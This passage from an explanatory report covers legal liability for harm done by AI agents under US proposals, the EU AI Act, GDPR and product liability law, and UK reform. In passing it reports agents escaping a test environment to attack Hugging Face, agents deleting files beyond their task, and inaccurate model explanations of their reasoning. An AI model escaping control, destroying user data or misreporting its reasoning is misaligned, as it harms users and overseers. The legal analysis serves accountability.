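Public reports do not make clear whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. On 2 October, LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reported only that they had announced plans to do so, and on 9 November Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if it passed.

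### Dogs, wolves and insurance

At the hearing, Ohm suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the federal hacking law when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He would reserve strict liability for attacks that cause serious physical injury or death. None of the companies reported any such injury in 2026, so the victims of that year's intrusions would have had to sue under the hacking law. The limit is well justified because a business can insure itself against a few days of lost sales, but a bankrupt or careful developer is little comfort to someone whose hospital lost power. European law goes further, and its strict liability for defective products also covers some property damage.

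Three researchers at Harvard, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, start from the question of who owns the agent. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes their scheme, which borrows from the way medieval English law treated dogs and wild animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether anyone can be held accountable for them:

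| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners pay for the harm their dogs do, whether the dog is a Pomeranian or a pit bull, but pit bulls need closer regulation. The researchers tolerate foxes but want governments to keep wolves away from anything dangerous.

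The agents that attacked Hugging Face were more like pit bulls that had got out of the yard than like wolves, because OpenAI owned the computers, had set the task and was able to stop the agents once it noticed them. Harvard Magazine presents the attack as one version of the wolf scenario, which captures how far the agents had escaped control but suggests that there was nobody to hold accountable. A developer should not be able to make its agents count as ownerless by guarding them badly.

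The later common law of animals offers a closer parallel to Hawley's bill. The keeper of a wild animal was strictly liable for the harm it did, but the keeper of a dog was strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was dangerous. Liability under the bill also depends on what the developer knew about its agent. The bill is more lenient than the old rule in that a developer with reasonable safeguards would escape liability, while the keeper of such a dog had to pay even if he had built a good fence. But the bill's penalties are much harsher, since the keeper normally faced only a claim for damages.

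Weinstock also suggests digital "dog tags", standard data that would show who owns an agent and what it is allowed to do. Hugging Face would have benefited from them, as five days passed between its disclosure of the attack and OpenAI's announcement. But tags work best on agents that stay within their permissions. An agent that breaks out of a test might not carry its tag, and Perplexity showed that a company may deliberately leave out an identifying signal.

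Weinstock proposes treating agents that nobody can trace to a person somewhat like corporations, with insurance pools or public funds to compensate victims. A pool could pay victims who would otherwise get nothing. Making the agent itself liable is riskier, because it has no money unless somebody provides it, and corporate law shields owners from some liability. A developer might welcome a rule that made its agent owe the damages instead.

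The experts at the October discussion considered compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which sets rules for liability and insurance in the American nuclear industry. They warned that such insurance would be hard to price, partly because different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. A shared weakness had already affected more than one company by August. Anthropic and Meta traced their incidents to the same problem in Irregular's test environment, and a person familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz that a further OpenAI intrusion had occurred in the same evaluation. An insurer covering all three companies could have faced claims from all of them at once.

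## European Union rules before and after harm

American lawmakers have concentrated on who should pay, or go to prison, after an AI agent has done damage. The European Union has separate laws for before and after harm. Its AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the developers and deployers of certain systems before any harm occurs, and its data protection law restricts making important decisions about people without human involvement. The Product Liability Directive makes developers compensate people harmed by defective software, even if the developers took all reasonable care. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

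### The AI Act's high-risk systems

Most of the AI Act's duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Some are part of products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Others are used in fields that the act lists, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and border control. The act excludes military systems, and cars mostly fall under separate vehicle rules. The list is based on field of use, not on how much a system does on its own. A program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter is therefore high-risk, while the wholesale firm's payment assistant probably isn't, although it moves money overnight with nobody watching.

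The act divides the work between the developer and the deployer:

| Requirement | What the developer must do | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions | Follow the instructions; supply suitable data where it controls the data |
| Robustness | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults | Monitor the system and suspend it if it becomes dangerous |
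| Predictability | Describe the system's limits and known hazards | Choose overseers who can understand them |
| Transparency | Build in automatic logs; make the output interpretable | Keep the logs it controls; explain certain decisions to the people affected |
| Protection against misuse | Consider foreseeable misuse; resist attacks such as poisoned training data | Keep to the intended use and any security instructions |

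The developer has most of the duties, which makes sense because only the developer can redesign the system. But a deployer takes over the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, changes it substantially, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. People who use AI for purely private purposes have no duties as deployers.

The act addresses predictability least. No article requires that anyone be able to predict what the system will do. The closest requirement is that the instructions state what accuracy to expect and which known circumstances could lead to harm. A hospital might learn from them that a scan-reading system is right 94% of the time and does worse on blurred images, but it would not learn which clear scans the system will misread. The act doesn't require the system to report its confidence, let alone to be more confident when it is right.

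The AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each action. The developer must design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it, and the deployer must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

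The system's design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Victor's experiment with drivers showed that awareness is weak protection against this bias. A deployer that took oversight seriously would plant known errors and count how many its staff caught.

Logging should help most when somebody has to explain an accident. The system must record events automatically throughout its life, and the developer and deployer must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a job applicant who first suspects discrimination a year later. People adversely affected by certain high-risk systems can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for it. Britain's self-driving law gives crash victims no comparable right.

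None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The rules for the listed fields were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for systems built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### When a machine decides about a person

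Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already restricts one kind of autonomous action. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. This covers the automatic refusal of an online loan application, for example, but not a film recommendation.

The duty applies to the organisation that decides how to use the data, usually the deployer. It may automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. Health data gets extra protection, so a European clinic that let IDx-DR diagnose patients on its own would usually need their explicit consent.

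A company can't avoid the rule by having an employee simply approve the software's output. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Amsterdam's court of appeal examined such a review in 2023, after Uber's software flagged several drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had looked at the cases before it deactivated the drivers' accounts, but the court thought the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

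Later that year the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to companies that only supply a score. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks then decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. Otherwise the bank and Schufa could both deny having made an automated decision, and the applicant would have nobody to ask about it.

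Suppose a bank employee checks 200 of an AI system's refusals in a seven-hour day, about one every two minutes. If she reverses 15 of them after reading the applicants' files, she seems to be really reviewing them. If she reverses none in a year, the bank will struggle to show that she decides anything. But a very accurate system would leave her little to reverse, so giving her some cases that the system had got wrong would be more informative.

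### Software as a product

The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't compensate anyone. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that liability remains a matter for national laws, some of which carry out EU directives. The most important of these directives for AI is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law. The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

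A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must take into account any ability the product has to learn after it is sold. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. A developer can't use this defence if the defect comes from software under its control or from the lack of a necessary safety update. The developer keeps control for as long as it can send updates. If it sells a safe agent in January and makes the agent unsafe with an update in March, the developer is liable for the resulting harm.

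The European Parliament and Council add in the preamble that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. This rejects Matthias's conclusion with respect to compensation, but part of his objection survives in the "development risk" defence. Under this defence, the developer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. California's AB 316 likewise allows arguments about what anyone could have foreseen. EU countries may restrict the development risk defence, and Finland's draft law omits it, according to a June 2026 commentary by the law firm Jones Day.

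If a defective model makes an agent defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the agent's developer or the model's developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. A hacker's involvement, such as planting an instruction in a web page, doesn't reduce the developer's liability if the product was defective. A contract can't limit what the developer owes an injured person, so a cap like the one that would leave the wholesale firm with £360 would have no effect here.

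A deployer, such as a clinic or taxi company, isn't liable under the directive merely because it used a defective system, but it may be liable if it substantially modified the system before putting it into service. Claims about careless use depend on national law.

### A family's photographs

Suppose that in February 2027 a couple in Munich subscribe to a new household agent that a Dutch company built on an American model. The father asks it to free some space on the family computer, and it permanently deletes 30,000 photographs covering 15 years. The family has no backup. A data recovery firm charges €1,600 and recovers two-thirds of them.

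The family can claim the €1,600, because the directive covers the cost of restoring private data. If they had kept a free copy elsewhere, they would probably have no material loss. A developer therefore has a financial reason to build in backups. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes backups as a way of controlling liability.

The 10,000 photographs that nobody can recover have almost no market value. Compensation for the family's distress depends on national law, and German law generally reserves such payments for injuries to the person. The family may therefore get the repair bill paid but receive nothing for losing the photographs. If the mother had also used some of the pictures to advertise her business, the directive would not cover their loss, because it excludes data with any professional use.

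To prove a defect, the family needs to know what the agent did. Once the family shows that its claim is plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, and an independent expert can examine source code or training data before the other side sees it.

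The log might show that the agent followed a shortcut out of the folder it was supposed to clear, like the coding agent that deleted a developer's live files. The court could then presume a defect because the agent had obviously malfunctioned. It could also presume that the defect caused the loss, since deleted files are a typical result of this kind of fault.

But the developer may have kept no log. The court should presume that a product is defective if it can't keep logs the law requires, so a breach of the AI Act's duties before harm can help a victim afterwards. This family would probably not benefit, because a household agent is unlikely to be high-risk and so the act would not require it to keep logs.

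They would have to rely on a different presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They would then need to show only that a defect is likely, not how the model works. The agent's account of why it deleted the photographs would be poor evidence for either side, since models' explanations of their reasoning are often inaccurate.

A product can work exactly as designed and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect. The developer therefore would not settle the matter by showing that it designed the agent to remove large, rarely opened files without asking, and that the photographs fitted that description. Most people would probably expect a household agent to ask before destroying irreplaceable files, or to keep a copy for a few weeks. A warning in the terms of service would not be enough to make an unsafe design safe. The father's lack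 of concentration might not help the developer either, because courts must consider how people can be expected to behave, including their lapses of attention.

The case would be much weaker if the agent had shown the father the folder, warned him that deletion was final and waited for him to agree, because it would then have followed his instructions with about as much care as anyone could expect. A court might still find a defect if the agent had asked him 60 such questions that evening and buried the important one among them. The court could then reduce the award because he had been careless too. If it put a quarter of the blame on him, the family would receive €1,200.

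Even under strict liability, therefore, a developer doesn't pay for every harm its agent does. The family doesn't have to show that the developer was careless, but the dispute about the design may involve much the same evidence, such as whether a confirmation step was practical.

The developer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out that this defence concerns the particular defect in the particular product. An obscure conflict with one brand of hard drive might still qualify, even though by 2027 the developer could hardly claim that deleting the wrong files was an unknown danger.

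### Losses that the directive leaves out

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damaged property and lost private data. It does not cover property that people use only for work, or purely financial losses. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough for a claim by itself. People generally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and their right to claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

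These limits exclude many of the losses that AI agents cause. Under the directive, the wholesale firm could not claim its £18,000, and the woman with ten air purifiers could not claim for the nine she didn't want. Lemkin's database at Replit held business data, and the volunteer whom a coding agent accused of discrimination suffered mainly harm to his reputation. A cyclist injured by a defective self-driving car would have a much better claim.

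In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with some of the excluded cases. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including those against deployers and those by companies, without introducing strict liability. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, they could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output, if the claimant proved the fault, that link was reasonably likely, and the output had caused the damage.

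Suppose a bank uses a scoring system on self-employed applicants, although the developer states in the instructions that it tested the system only on employees. The bank refuses a self-employed woman a mortgage. She can show that the bank ignored the instructions, but not that this affected her score. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed that it affected her score. She would still have needed a national law that allowed compensation for her kind of loss.

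The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, during what Micallef Grimaud calls a period of soul-searching about over-regulation. The AI Act will still regulate how deployers use high-risk systems, but no general EU law will help victims prove that a deployer's breach of those rules caused their loss.

### Which countries are ready

A directive works through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. At least four states have passed theirs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having done so, and Germany published its law on 27 October.

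Other countries will miss the deadline. The Swedish bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government says it will meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In the autumn, Eversheds Sutherland counted 13 countries, including France and Spain, that had reported no significant progress.

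The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If the family lived in Dublin and Ireland still had no new law, Irish courts would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as possible. If that failed, the family might have to sue the state for missing the deadline.

Whether a product falls under the old or new rules may also be hard to establish. Jones Day notes that products already on the market stay under the old rules, but that a substantial modification can bring one under the new rules. If a company launched an agent in November 2026 and updated it every week, the parties might argue about which update, if any, had made it a new product.

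### Britain's proposed choice for developers

The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, though Northern Ireland must adopt it. Britain's strict liability law dates from 1987. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* summarises an expert group's statement that this law typically covers AI only inside a physical product. It would cover a robot vacuum cleaner that started a fire, but probably not a household agent supplied as software.

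The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposes to change this in its *Product liability* consultation. Like the EU, it would bring software, AI systems and lost data into the scheme. The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The commission expects to make its final recommendations late that year, and the government can reject them.

Its most original idea applies when evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026), the developer could either accept the alleged defect and pay damages that start at 50% but may go up or down, or contest the defect, in which case it would have to prove that the product was not defective.

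Let D be the full damages, q the developer's chance of proving the product safe, and C the cost of trying. If damages stay at 50% and the claimant can prove causation, accepting the defect costs D ÷ 2, while contesting it costs (1 − q) × D + C on average. Contesting is cheaper only if:

**q > ½ + C ÷ D**

For a £1 million injury and £100,000 of expert evidence, the developer should contest the defect if it thinks its chance of winning is above 60%. For £1,600 of data recovery, it should accept the defect whenever the evidence would cost more than £800, even if it is sure to win. The family would then get £800 without a long argument about the model. However, families with strong and weak claims might receive the same amount, as long as both had an arguable case.

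The claimant would still have to prove that the defect caused the damage. The commission proposes no presumption of causation, although it has asked for views on one, according to Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026). The EU rules would refuse compensation for the mother's business pictures, whereas the commission would reduce it in proportion to their professional use.

The commission also lists seven principles of safety, and a product that fell short on any one of them would be defective. Under one principle, a product would be defective if the producer could reasonably have reduced the risk without losing the product's benefits. The family could argue that keeping deleted photographs for 30 days would have reduced the risk in this way. Another principle covers products that are materially riskier than others available at the time with comparable or greater benefits. Mondaq expects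 the principles to make defects easier to prove but doubts that they can work alongside the existing general test. Legal 500 thinks the overall effect will match that of EU law. The comparison with rival products seems to differ from EU law, though, because under the directive a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

### Objections from industry and consumers

Businesses worry most about the presumptions. Jones Day argues that they could seriously weaken the rule that claimants must prove their case, and that makers of complex products may have to prove their products are safe before anyone has proved a defect. The directive doesn't define terms such as "plausibility" or "excessive difficulty", so a company selling in 27 countries can't be sure how courts will apply them. Companies also fear that disclosure will expose trade secrets, and that collective lawsuits and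 outside funding for litigation will lead to more claims.

The first objection seems overstated, because the family must still show that a defect is likely before a court presumes one because proof is difficult. The developer can respond with records the family has never seen, and a company that kept good records should be able to defend a safe product. Uncertainty about how the rules apply in different countries is a stronger objection. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulty test, so the same family might win in Finland but lose in Germany.

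Consumer advocates answer that victims know far less about the product than the company that built it. They can also point out that manufacturers can spread losses across their customers, one of the original reasons for strict liability listed in Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026).

BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, thought the burden on victims would be too heavy even under the AI Liability Directive, because they would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault in a system they couldn't examine. It said in 2022 that people would be better protected against a lawnmower that shredded their shoes than against a credit-scoring system that discriminated against them. The new directive extends the product liability rules that cover lawnmowers to software, including software that deletes photographs. A woman who loses a mortgage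 because of a biased score can ask for a human review and an explanation, but she can't claim compensation for her financial loss under the directive.
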